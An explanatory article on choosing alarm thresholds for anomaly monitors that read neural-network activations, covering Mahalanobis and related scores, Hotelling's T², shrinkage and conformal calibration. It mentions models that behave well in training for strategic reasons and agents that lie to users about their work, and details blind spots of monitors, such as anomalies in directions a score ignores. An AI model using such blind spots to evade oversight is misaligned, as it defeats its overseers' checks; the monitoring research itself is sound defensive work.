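# Setting alarm thresholds for anomaly detectors on neural network activations with limited calibration data

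## What an alarm threshold on network activations has to do

An activation-based anomaly monitor is a program that runs alongside a neural network, reads its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and raises an alarm when they look unlike those produced by ordinary inputs. Developers of language models and image classifiers build such monitors to catch misuse, hidden faults in a model's behaviour, and kinds of input that were absent from the training data. Each monitor reduces the activations to a single score and raises the alarm if that score is above a threshold.

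The threshold determines what fraction of ordinary cases raise a false alarm, and operators usually want to choose that rate in advance. To do so, they need trusted examples of ordinary behaviour, but they often have only tens or hundreds, while each activation vector has thousands of entries. Statisticians can prove a good deal about thresholds set under these conditions, but the proofs rest on assumptions that real networks and traffic may violate.

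### From activations to one score

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and the list's length is the dimension, d. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one activation per token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. These monitors read the activations at one layer from the middle of the model. The dimension is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two small language models that anyone can download.

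Activation monitors are attractive partly because they add very little cost, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. A second language model that reads every conversation could double the bill. The workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* also found that the errors of simple activation monitors did not correlate with those of text classifiers, which is some evidence that the two kinds of monitor miss different things.

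An alarm normally concerns a whole conversation, which may contain thousands of tokens, so the monitor has to combine many activations into one number. It can average the token scores or take the highest. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long conversation. The maximum avoids this, but it is more likely to be high by chance when the conversation is long.

Four ways of scoring a single activation x come up again and again. The oldest is the Mahalanobis distance. Let μ be the mean of the normal activations and Σ their covariance matrix, a d × d table whose entry in row i, column j records how the i-th and j-th numbers vary together. The score is

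s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

the squared distance from the mean, measured in units of the normal spread in each direction. A small departure counts for a lot in a direction where normal activations hardly vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this to image classifiers, with one mean for each class of image, one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and the distance to the nearest class as the score.

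Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, objected that the Mahalanobis score treats each class as Gaussian, and that the activations they checked failed a Gaussian test. They instead rescale every activation to length one and score x by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the normal examples, which requires no covariance matrix.

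The residual score is the length of the part of an activation x that the leading principal components don't capture. These components are the directions along which normal activations vary most. If they are the columns of a matrix P, and x is measured from a chosen origin, the score is s(x) = ‖x − PPᵀx‖. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses it as one part of a combined score for image classifiers.

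The last score is the linear probe, s(x) = wᵀx + b. Training sets the weights w and the offset b to separate labelled normal and abnormal examples. The other three scores need only normal examples.

No anomaly score works best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared about twenty scores on image classifiers and found that the best family of scores depended on the network's architecture and on how far the anomalies were from the normal data. For instance, residual-type scores performed best on fine-tuned vision transformers but less well on convolutional networks.

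### Why flag departures from normal at all

If examples of the bad behaviour exist, a trained probe is the obvious tool. The reason to use the other three scores is that nobody has examples of some failures, and the first occurrence of such a failure may be the one that matters.

Paul Christiano gave this idea its best-known form in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and an AI model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. On a set of trusted cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, the model again predicts a picture of a safe diamond, but this time a thief is going to tamper with the cameras. There are no labelled examples of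 tampering to learn from. Christiano suggests finding the normal reason for the model's prediction on the trusted cases and flagging any new case where the prediction comes about in some other way.

An alarm on network activations should fire when the model uses an unusual mechanism, even if the input looks innocuous. Unlike an ordinary outlier detector, it should not fire on a strange input that the model handles with its usual mechanism. One intended use is to catch a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and stops once people rely on it.

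The full proposal needs a formal account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, and ARC was still looking for one when Christiano wrote. Practical monitors use statistics instead. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, hypothesise that abnormal behaviour will produce activations that are outliers relative to those of normal behaviour. They fitted Mahalanobis and neighbour-based scores to trusted examples alone and got mixed results on models they had trained to behave oddly.

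Christiano points out that the monitor may also flag harmless behaviour that is new. If no one tries to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases, a clever and legitimate defence against a real robber is as novel as camera tampering, and the monitor may flag both. Any guarantee on a threshold's false-alarm rate therefore covers only cases like the trusted ones, not harmless cases that differ from them.

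### Three sets of data and two shortages

Building and testing a monitor requires three separate datasets. The fitting set contains the normal examples used to define the score, for instance by estimating a mean and covariance, storing neighbours or computing principal components. The calibration set contains n other normal examples, whose scores determine the threshold. The test set contains both normal examples and anomalies, and engineers use it only to measure the finished monitor's performance.

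Fitting and calibration need separate examples because a score behaves differently on the examples used to fit it than on new ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) makes this split a condition of the standard guarantee, since a score fixed beforehand depends no more on the calibration cases than on new normal cases. In an extreme case without the split, the mean and covariance are computed from 300 activations with d = 4,096, using the pseudoinverse, the standard substitute when a matrix has no inverse. Barring coincidences among the points, all 300 then get a Mahalanobis score of exactly 299, whatever the data. Those scores carry no information about how new normal cases will spread, so a threshold based on them would be arbitrary.

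A test set from the same source as the calibration set cannot show how well the threshold works on other traffic. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose their thresholds on one distribution of prompts and tested them on others, including much longer texts.

Small samples hurt in two places, and the remedies have little to do with each other.

The first shortage concerns the score. The covariance matrix of d-dimensional activations is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. For d = 4,096 that is about 8.4 million, and 300 trusted activations supply only 300 × 4,096 numbers, about 1.2 million, to estimate them. The 300 points vary in at most 299 directions around their mean. In the other 3,797 directions the estimated spread is zero, so the Mahalanobis formula, which divides by the spread, fails. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*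 (2019) describes this failure for image networks, along with numerical problems that grow with dimension. Its method cut the dimension by up to 90% in places while keeping 99.5% of the information in the features. Engineers can also use shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix toward a simpler one that can be inverted stably, or choose a score that doesn't need a covariance matrix.

None of that helps with the second shortage, which concerns the threshold. Once each case has been reduced to a single score, d no longer matters. The threshold should be a point that only a small share of normal scores exceed, and few calibration scores lie near it. With n = 300 and a target of 1%, about three scores should fall above the right threshold, give or take two. With a target of 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that none of them does (0.999 to the power 300), in which case the calibration set does not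 directly show how much further the tail extends.

Every trusted example used to fit the detector also leaves one fewer for calibrating the threshold. The effective sample size can differ between the two tasks. Three hundred conversations may contain a hundred thousand tokens, each with its own activation. These activations help somewhat in estimating the covariance matrix, even though tokens from one conversation resemble each other. But if the monitor raises one alarm per conversation, n for calibration is still 300.

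### Good ranking, useless threshold

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a normal case raises an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of anomalous cases that do. Raising the threshold never increases either rate. The receiver operating characteristic is the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, and researchers often prefer to summarize a monitor by the area under this curve (AUROC), which involves no threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal case. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

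A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect nothing at the false-alarm rate an operator can tolerate. For example, a monitor might score 970 of 1,000 normal cases between 0 and 1, and the other 30, perhaps documents in an unusual format, between 9 and 10. If fifty anomalies all score between 4 and 5, each outranks 97% of the normal cases, so the AUROC is 0.97. A threshold of 3 catches all fifty anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 3%. But if the operator can tolerate only 1%, the threshold has to be between 9 and 10, above every anomaly, and the detection rate is zero. In general, false-alarm rates below 1% cover one hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a monitor that detects nothing in that range can still have an AUROC of 0.99.

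A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most of its targets when the false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise runs in which an AI agent told its user something false about its work. On 37 such runs and 295 others, the AUROC was 0.979. The probe caught all 37 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 21 at 2% and 7 at 1%. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because the false-alarm rates are per turn and the detection rates are per run. An honest run with many turns has many chances to raise an alarm.

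AUROC also doesn't depend on the absolute values of the scores. Adding 3 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but a threshold chosen beforehand is now in the wrong place. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on successors of the model they came from, but a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

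Papers on image classifiers often report results at a threshold, usually as "FPR at 95% TPR", the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. This figure is easy to misread because the positives are the normal images, as Lee and colleagues state. Sun and colleagues follow the same convention. The threshold lets 95% of normal images through, so it allows 5% false alarms, and the "false positives" are anomalies that the monitor missed. On one standard benchmark, Sun and colleagues report an average of 29.15% for nearest neighbours and 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance, which correspond to detection rates of about 71% and 62% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

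### What a tolerable rate looks like

Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how rare anomalies are. Suppose a monitor handles a million normal cases and ten anomalies a day, and catches all ten.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Normal cases needed to expect one above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% | 20 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
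| 0.01% | 100 | 9.1% | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 100,000 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, reviewers would go through about a thousand alarms for each real one. At 0.01%, one alarm in eleven is real, which a small team could probably manage. The table assumes perfect detection, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold also suppresses genuine anomalies, as Hennhöfer and colleagues note. If only five of the ten anomalies are still detected at 0.01%, the share of alarms that are real falls to 4.8%.

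A higher false alarm rate can be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check. In one design by Kramár and colleagues, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a full language model. But if an alarm interrupts a user or requires human review, the tolerable rate is more likely to be near the bottom of the table. With 300 calibration cases, simple counting gives a rough threshold for a 1% rate. For 0.01%, the operator has to find thousands more trusted cases or assume something about the shape of the score distribution's tail.

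## Theory: thresholds derived from a Gaussian model when dimensions rival samples

The best-known assumption about the tail of the scores is that normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution. This assumption determines the distribution of the Mahalanobis score, so an operator can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate, even 0.01%, without a calibration set. This works when the fitting examples far outnumber the dimensions. When there are about as many dimensions as examples, the textbook threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate can produce a rate of 97%, and the problem doesn't show up in the scores of the fitting examples.

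### The chi-squared rule

Suppose first that a developer knows the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the non-anomalous activations exactly. If an activation x is Gaussian, multiplying x − μ by Σ^(−1/2) gives d independent standard normal numbers. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squares, so it has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives this as the standard rule. The usual threshold is a quantile of this distribution.

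A chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom has mean d and variance 2d. For d = 100, normal scores therefore average 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. The threshold is 135.8 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and about 161 for 0.01%.

The rule is sensitive to the Gaussian assumption. If the d standardised numbers are independent but not Gaussian, each contributes 2 + γ to the variance of the score, where γ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are (zero for a Gaussian). With Laplace-distributed numbers, γ is 3, the standard deviation of the score rises from 14 to 22, and about 7% of normal cases exceed 136. Real features may well be non-Gaussian too, since the image features that Sun and colleagues checked failed a Gaussian test.

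### The exact law when the covariance is an estimate

In practice the developer has to estimate the mean and covariance. With no calibration set in this approach, let n be the number of fitting examples. Their average is x̄, their sample covariance matrix is

S = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ,

and the score of a new activation x is

T² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄).

This is a form of Hotelling's T². If the activations are Gaussian and n is larger than d, its distribution is known exactly.

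The new point x and the sample mean x̄ both vary, so x − x̄ has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ. The squared distance between them, measured with the true covariance, is therefore (1 + 1/n) times a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom.

Replacing Σ with S multiplies the squared distance by (n − 1)/C, where C is an independent chi-squared variable with only n − d degrees of freedom. This holds for Gaussian data because S is independent of x̄ and (n − 1)S follows the Wishart distribution, the matrix version of chi-squared. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) uses the same two facts to derive Hotelling's law for sample means.

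The score is thus a ratio of two chi-squared variables. Dividing each by its degrees of freedom gives an F variable, and the result is

T² ~ [d(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d))] · F(d, n − d).

*Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on monitoring manufacturing processes, gives this limit for a future observation and uses the chi-squared limit only when the covariance is known.

With d = 100 and n = 200, the factor in front is almost exactly 200, and an F variable with 100 and 100 degrees of freedom averages 100/98, so new normal points average about 204. About 97% of them exceed the chi-squared threshold of 136 and raise an alarm. The correct threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is about 320. Nearly all of the inflation comes from inverting the estimated covariance, and estimating the mean adds only half a percent through the factor 1 + 1/n.

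More data helps, but slowly. With d still at 100:

| Fitting examples | Average score of new normal points | False-alarm rate at the chi-squared threshold of 136 | Threshold that gives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 204 | 97% | 320 |
| 500 | 126 | 29% | 178 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 8% | 154 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1.3% | 137 |

Ten examples per dimension sounds generous, and it still gives eight times the intended rate of false alarms.

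The F threshold corrects the false-alarm rate but does not recover the detection power lost by estimating the covariance. Suppose an anomaly is an ordinary activation shifted by 6 units of normal spread, which adds 36 to the expected squared distance. With a known covariance and a threshold of 136, the monitor detects about half of such anomalies. With a covariance estimated from 200 examples and the correct threshold of 320, it detects about one in five. The shift would have to be about 7.7 units for the monitor to detect half again.

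The 1% is also an average over all the fitting sets the developer might have drawn, so the rate for the set they did draw will be somewhat higher or lower.

A recent theorem seems to support using the F law without Gaussian data. *When is Hotelling's T² asymptotically F-distributed?* (Li, Pan and Zhou, 2026) studies data whose entries are independent and identically distributed, possibly after a linear transformation. If the entries are symmetric about zero with finite variance, the F approximation becomes accurate as n grows for any d below n. Without symmetry, and with d/n approaching a constant between 0 and 1, it still becomes accurate if the probability of an entry larger than x falls faster than x^(−5/2). The approximation fails completely for some skewed distributions with heavier tails.

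But their statistic tests the mean of the whole sample, and averaging removes most of the effect of how individual entries are distributed. A monitor instead scores one new activation. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions*, point out that the effect of kurtosis vanishes for a sample mean as n grows. For a single observation, kurtosis still affects the variance of the score, as in the Laplace example. So the theorem doesn't justify trusting the F threshold on activations with heavy tails.

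### Why the fitting examples look well behaved

A natural check, scoring the fitting examples themselves, would make the threshold look safe, perhaps even a little cautious. With d = 100 and n = 200, their scores average 99.5, almost exactly what the chi-squared rule predicts, and probably none of the 200 exceeds 136.

The average fitting score of 99.5 provides no evidence about the activations' distribution. When S is invertible, the fitting scores always sum to (n − 1)d, because the same points determine the matrix that rescales them. Their average is therefore d(n − 1)/n whether or not the activations are Gaussian.

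For Gaussian data the whole distribution of these scores is known. Williams, Woodall and colleagues, in *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T² Statistic*, give it as

T²ᵢ · n/(n − 1)² ~ Beta(d/2, (n − d − 1)/2).

In the example, this gives the fitting points' scores a standard deviation of about 9.9, compared with 41 for new points. A beta variable can't exceed 1, so no fitting point can score above (n − 1)²/n, or 198, although the average new point scores 204. The cap exists because an extreme fitting point pulls the mean toward itself and stretches the covariance in its own direction, while a new point affects neither estimate.

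In quality engineering, Phase I means checking the points that produced the estimates, and Phase II means monitoring new ones. Williams and colleagues mention a 1993 paper that confused the two by applying Phase II limits to Phase I data, using a related covariance estimate. With the ordinary estimate and the numbers above, that mistake would set the threshold at 320 for points whose scores can never exceed 198.

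### When there are no more examples than dimensions

The F law requires n to be larger than d. Otherwise S has no inverse, and using the pseudoinverse instead makes all the fitting scores equal, as in the earlier example of 300 activations.

To see why, stack the n centred activations as the rows of a matrix X. With the pseudoinverse S⁺, the fitting scores are the diagonal entries of

X S⁺ Xᵀ = (n − 1) · X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ,

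which is n − 1 times the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Each column sums to zero because of the centring. If the points are in general position, meaning that no coincidence puts them in a smaller subspace than necessary, and d is at least n − 1, the columns span every list of n numbers that sums to zero. The projection onto that space is I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of ones. The data have dropped out of the formula. Every diagonal entry is 1 − 1/n, so every fitting point has the same squared distance, (n − 1)²/n.

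For 300 activations, this is 298.003. The earlier figure of 299 comes from dividing by n instead of n − 1 in the covariance formula. The scores are already all equal at n = d + 1, where S is still invertible.

Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, describe the same result geometrically. After standardisation, three points in general position always form the same equilateral triangle, four points in three or more dimensions form the same regular tetrahedron, and so on. Every point is a corner of the figure, so none lies inside it.

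New normal points differ in their scores, but the fitting scores don't show how. Suppose a model is fitted to 300 Gaussian activations with d = 4,096. Every fitting point scores 298 in both of the following cases. If the true variance is the same in every direction, new normal points average about 24, so a threshold near 298 would practically never raise an alarm. If 290 directions share nearly all the variance, new normal points average more than 10,000, and the same threshold would raise an alarm on practically everything.

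The pseudoinverse also gives zero weight to the 3,797 directions in which the fitting set does not vary, so a departure of any size confined to those directions leaves the score unchanged.

Very high dimension can help with finding outliers in a batch already collected, which is a different problem from setting an alarm threshold for future traffic. Choi and Marron (2019), in *Theory of high-dimensional outliers*, recall that when d is much larger than n, data points tend to lie near the surface of a sphere, at nearly equal distances from one another. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *DOD*, use this regularity by comparing each point's list of distances to all the others with the typical list. They prove that as d grows, the outliers in a batch separate completely from the rest. Their proof assumes that outliers differ from normal points by a fixed amount per coordinate on average, either in mean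 or in variance, so it doesn't cover an anomaly that shows up in only a handful of directions.

### How sample eigenvalues spread

Random-matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices, explains where the inflation comes from when n is still larger than d. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal directions, and the Mahalanobis score divides by them:

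T² = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ(x − x̄))² / λᵢ,

where uᵢ is the i-th principal direction of S and λᵢ the sample variance along it.

Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction. All the true eigenvalues are then 1, and with unlimited data the sample eigenvalues would be too. With d and n both large and d/n fixed at a value φ below 1, they instead spread over the interval from (1 − √φ)² to (1 + √φ)². The Marchenko–Pastur theorem gives their density as

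w(x) = √((x − (1 − √φ)²)((1 + √φ)² − x)) / (2πφx).

For φ = 0.5, as in the example with 100 dimensions and 200 examples, the eigenvalues run from 0.086 to 2.91. All of this spread comes from sampling error rather than the network. The theorem holds in the limit, but it also describes finite samples well. When Robinson and Latimer simulated 5,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, the histogram of eigenvalues closely followed the theorem's curve.

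The sample eigenvalues still average 1, but their inverses average more than 1. The largest eigenvalue, 2.91, becomes 0.34, and the smallest, 0.086, becomes 11.7. The average of 1/λ is 1/(1 − φ), which is 2 here, so new points score about 200 instead of 100. For 500, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the same formula gives scores of 125, 111 and 101, in line with the table.

The fitting points happened to vary little in the directions with the smallest sample eigenvalues. New points vary by the usual amount there, and the score divides that variation by the eigenvalue, 0.086, so each such direction adds about 12 to the average score of a new point. It adds about 1 for the fitting points, because the eigenvalue is their own variance in that direction.

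Real activations have very unequal variances, and the large variances are easier to estimate. Choi and Marron review the theory for a few large eigenvalues above a flat background. A sample eigenvalue separates visibly from the rest only if the true variance is more than 1 + √φ times the background, which is 1.7 times for φ = 0.5. If n stays fixed while d grows, the true variance along a leading direction must instead grow faster than d for the estimated direction to converge to the true one. If it grows more slowly than d, the angle between the estimated and true directions approaches 90 degrees.

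### Shrinkage

All the usual repairs stop the score from dividing by spuriously small eigenvalues. Linear shrinkage, which Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf made popular, replaces the sample covariance by

Σ̂ = (1 − ρ)S + ρνI,

where ν is the average sample eigenvalue, I the identity matrix, and ρ a number between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay as they are, and each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − ρ)λ + ρν. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 1, the range from 0.086 to 2.91 narrows to between 0.54 and 1.96. Eigenvalues of zero become ρν, so the matrix has an inverse even when n is smaller than d.

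Ledoit and Wolf choose ρ to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. The best value, which they estimate from the data, is E‖S − Σ‖² / E‖S − νI‖², where ν is the true average variance. A monitor's score uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so minimising the error in the matrix itself isn't quite the right goal. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) instead adjusts each eigenvalue to improve the estimate of the Mahalanobis distance, for data near a low-dimensional subspace with added noise.

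The exact F law no longer holds after shrinkage. Hotelling's score has the same distribution whatever the true covariance is, because any linear transformation of the activations transforms S in the same way and cancels out. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to S prevents this cancellation. The distribution of the shrunk score then depends on the true covariance, which the developer doesn't know, so the threshold can't be looked up in a table.

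Shrinkage also makes the monitor less sensitive to anomalies in directions of low variance. If normal activations in some direction have a true variance of only 0.01, a departure of 1 unit adds 100 to the score when the covariance is known. With ρ = 0.1 and an average variance of 1, shrinkage raises the eigenvalue to 0.109, and the same departure adds about 9. Shrinkage reduces the contribution of these directions whether their measured variance is low by chance or because of how the network works, and the data alone cannot fully distinguish the two cases.

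### Diagonal covariance

A more drastic simplification is to ignore correlations altogether and use

s(x) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² / sⱼ²,

where sⱼ² is the sample variance of the j-th coordinate. This requires d variances in place of d(d + 1)/2 covariances. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021), which builds a control chart on this score, notes that two observations are enough to estimate a variance, whatever the dimension. Two give a very poor estimate, but the errors don't compound as they do in a full inverse. With 200 examples and 100 Gaussian coordinates, new normal points average 101.5, compared with 204 for the full covariance.

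Correlation now affects the threshold. It leaves the average score unchanged, but the variance becomes about 2·tr(R²), where R is the correlation matrix. This equals 2d only if the coordinates are uncorrelated. With 100 coordinates and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the standard deviation would be about 45 instead of 14, and about 14% of normal cases would exceed 136 even if the variances were known perfectly.

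The diagonal score also misses broken correlations. Suppose two coordinates have a correlation of 0.95, and a new activation is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in one and 1.5 below in the other. The diagonal score is 4.5, which is unremarkable, while the full Mahalanobis score is 90. *Multivariate Control Charts* gives a real example from a small manufacturing dataset with two strongly correlated measurements. The joint chart flags two of the 20 groups of items, while separate charts flag none. This is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to detect unusual mechanisms inside a network, since it might have to catch unusual combinations of individually ordinary values.

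### Projection on leading components

The third repair keeps the k directions in which normal activations vary most and drops the rest:

sₖ(x) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (uᵢᵀ(x − x̄))² / λᵢ.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, use a version of this for pretrained image models, with distances to class means. They argue that a new dataset may use only part of a large model's activation space, which leaves some eigenvalues close to zero, and that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance magnifies noise in the corresponding directions. Their rule keeps enough components to account for 99% of the variance, or 95% if the last component needed to reach 95% still has more than 1% of the first component's variance. Averaged within groups of test sets, the method beat both the Euclidean and the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons measure how well the method separates anomalies from normal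 images, and don't show that a threshold computed in advance would hold.

In theory, dropping directions can help even when the covariance is known. Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016), in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, consider Gaussian data with outliers shifted in a small, fixed number of directions. The expected gap between an outlier's squared distance and a normal point's does not depend on the number of dimensions, d, but the gap's standard deviation grows like 2√d. They write that the chance of the outlier scoring higher falls toward zero as d grows, but their proposition implies that it falls toward one half, which is no better than guessing. For the anomaly shifted by 6 units of spread, the AUROC is above 0.99 with 10 dimensions, about 0.94 with 100, and about 0.61 with 4,096.

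It is hard to know which directions to keep. Archimbaud and colleagues look for directions that reveal outliers already present in the dataset, which make up at most about 2% of it, but a fitting set of trusted examples is supposed to contain none. The leading components are the directions of greatest normal variation, and anomalies may not appear there. An anomaly entirely within the discarded directions does not change the score. One way to catch such anomalies is the residual score of Wang and colleagues, which measures the length of the discarded part, but it needs its own threshold.

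If the developer fixes k directions without looking at the fitting data, the F law still holds with k in place of d. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) uses the law in this form for projected measurements from industrial processes. With 10 such directions and 200 examples, the 1% threshold is about 25, close to the chi-squared value of 23, because the examples far outnumber the dimensions.

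Leading components, however, are estimated from the fitting data, so new normal points score lower than the law predicts, the opposite of the earlier error. The top sample eigenvalues are too large, partly because the procedure selects directions in which the sample happened to vary a lot. If the true variance is again 1 in all 100 directions and we keep the top 10 components from 200 examples, new normal points score about 4 on average instead of 10. A threshold of 25 would then almost never raise an alarm and would miss many anomalies. The bias is much smaller when the true leading variances are far larger than the rest.

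### A theorem for the shrunk score

Robinson and Latimer went some way toward recovering a threshold for shrinkage. Their setting matches a monitor's: n reference observations, one new observation with the same covariance, and the question of whether its mean is the same. The score is

T̃² = (x − x̄)ᵀ f(S) (x − x̄),

where the function f, called a shrinker, replaces 1/λ for each sample eigenvalue λ. Linear shrinkage has the form f(λ) = 1/(aλ + b). They allow much more flexible functions, because two adjustable numbers can't describe a complicated set of variances.

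The main obstacle is that the average of T̃² depends on the true covariance. The theory of nonlinear shrinkage gets around this by estimating the true variance along each sample direction uᵢ from the pattern of all the sample eigenvalues. If d̃(λᵢ) is that estimate, the average score of a new normal point is approximately

Σᵢ f(λᵢ) d̃(λᵢ),

and the developer can compute this from the fitting data. When the true covariance is the identity, the limiting version of the estimate is 1 for every sample eigenvalue, including the ones at 0.086 and 2.91. A similar but longer formula gives the scale of the score.

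The first theorem states that when d and n are large, the score centred and rescaled in this way is approximately normal with mean zero under the null hypothesis. It also bounds the probability that the score exceeds a threshold. The other two theorems identify the shrinker with the best guaranteed detection rate and give a version that a developer can compute. For Gaussian data, this shrinker has the highest asymptotic power.

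The assumptions are fairly demanding:

- Each activation is a linear mixture of independent, identically distributed components whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- The true eigenvalues stay between fixed positive bounds, although the theory extends to a few very large ones.
- The ratio d/n approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1.
- For the optimality results, the developer specifies in advance how anomalies are likely to be distributed over directions.

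A single new observation can't show which directions anomalies tend to take. The two standard assumptions are that all directions are equally likely or that anomalies follow the same covariance as normal data, which makes them hard to detect. Robinson and Latimer report that their method has up to 50% more power than leading competitors at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. In simulations, it kept most of its advantage when the assumption was wrong. On a real dataset of radio signal strengths, recorded in a laboratory as people came and went, it performed about as well as the best competitor.

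The guarantee on false alarms is weaker than Hotelling's. The variance of the limiting normal distribution depends on the excess kurtosis, so a developer who doesn't assume Gaussian data has to estimate the kurtosis or bound the tails, and the bound contains constants that may be hard to determine. The normal approximation is also least accurate far out in the tail, where thresholds for low false-alarm rates lie. Even with a known covariance, exactly Gaussian data and d = 100, a normal approximation to the score puts the 0.01% threshold at about 153 instead of 161, which makes the actual false-alarm rate five to six times the intended rate.

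The theorem also covers only d/n below 1. Above 1, many sample eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the developer has to choose a common positive value for them as well as decide how to treat the others. Robinson and Latimer call this singular case one of significant practical interest, but offer only an outline, code and some simulations for it, with no theorem. For activations with 4,096 entries, the theorem requires more than 4,096 independent fitting examples, and comfortably more for the limit to be a good approximation. With 300 examples, a developer can still compute a shrunk, diagonal or projected score and rank cases by it, but has to set the threshold using the scores of normal examples kept out of the fitting set.

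## Theory: thresholds read from ranked calibration scores

An operator who holds out n normal examples from fitting can set the threshold by ranking their scores. This method requires no Gaussian model, and its limit on false alarms holds for any n, however small. The limit can be either marginal or calibration-conditional. A marginal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, while a calibration-conditional guarantee holds with stated confidence for the set they did draw. The calibration-conditional guarantee requires about three times as many examples for the same target.

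### The rank argument

Suppose the developer has fixed the scoring function before looking at the calibration set. The n calibration cases and one new normal case are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as with independent draws from one source. If they are exchangeable, then ignoring ties, every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score therefore has probability 1/(n + 1) of holding any given rank, and probability r/(n + 1) of being among the r highest.

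The conformal p-value expresses this rank as a number:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever p(x) ≤ α, a normal case triggers one with probability at most α. Ties only increase p, so the bound still holds.

A fixed threshold can be set at the r-th largest calibration score, where r is the largest whole number not above α(n + 1), so that the detector raises an alarm when a new score exceeds it. With n = 300 and α = 1%, α(n + 1) is 3.01, so the threshold is the third-largest score and the false-alarm probability is 3/301, just under 1%. If the threshold were the fourth-largest score, exactly 1% of the calibration cases (three) would exceed it, but the false-alarm probability would be 4/301, or 1.33%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that the operator has to aim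 slightly below the target because the share of calibration cases above a threshold is a noisy estimate of the true rate.

The argument uses only the order of the scores, which any increasing transformation preserves. It therefore holds whether the scores come from 4,096 dimensions or one, and whether or not their distribution has heavy tails.

The bound on false alarms holds even when the score is useless for detecting anomalies. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) set thresholds by rank for detectors that use features from pretrained vision networks to find defects in factory images. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, a Mahalanobis-type detector raised false alarms on 4.8% of normal images of one type but missed 91% of the small defects in images of that type.

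### Where dimension comes back

Dimension still affects the detection rate. Like the F threshold, a ranked threshold corrects the false-alarm rate but does not recover the detection power lost in estimating the covariance.

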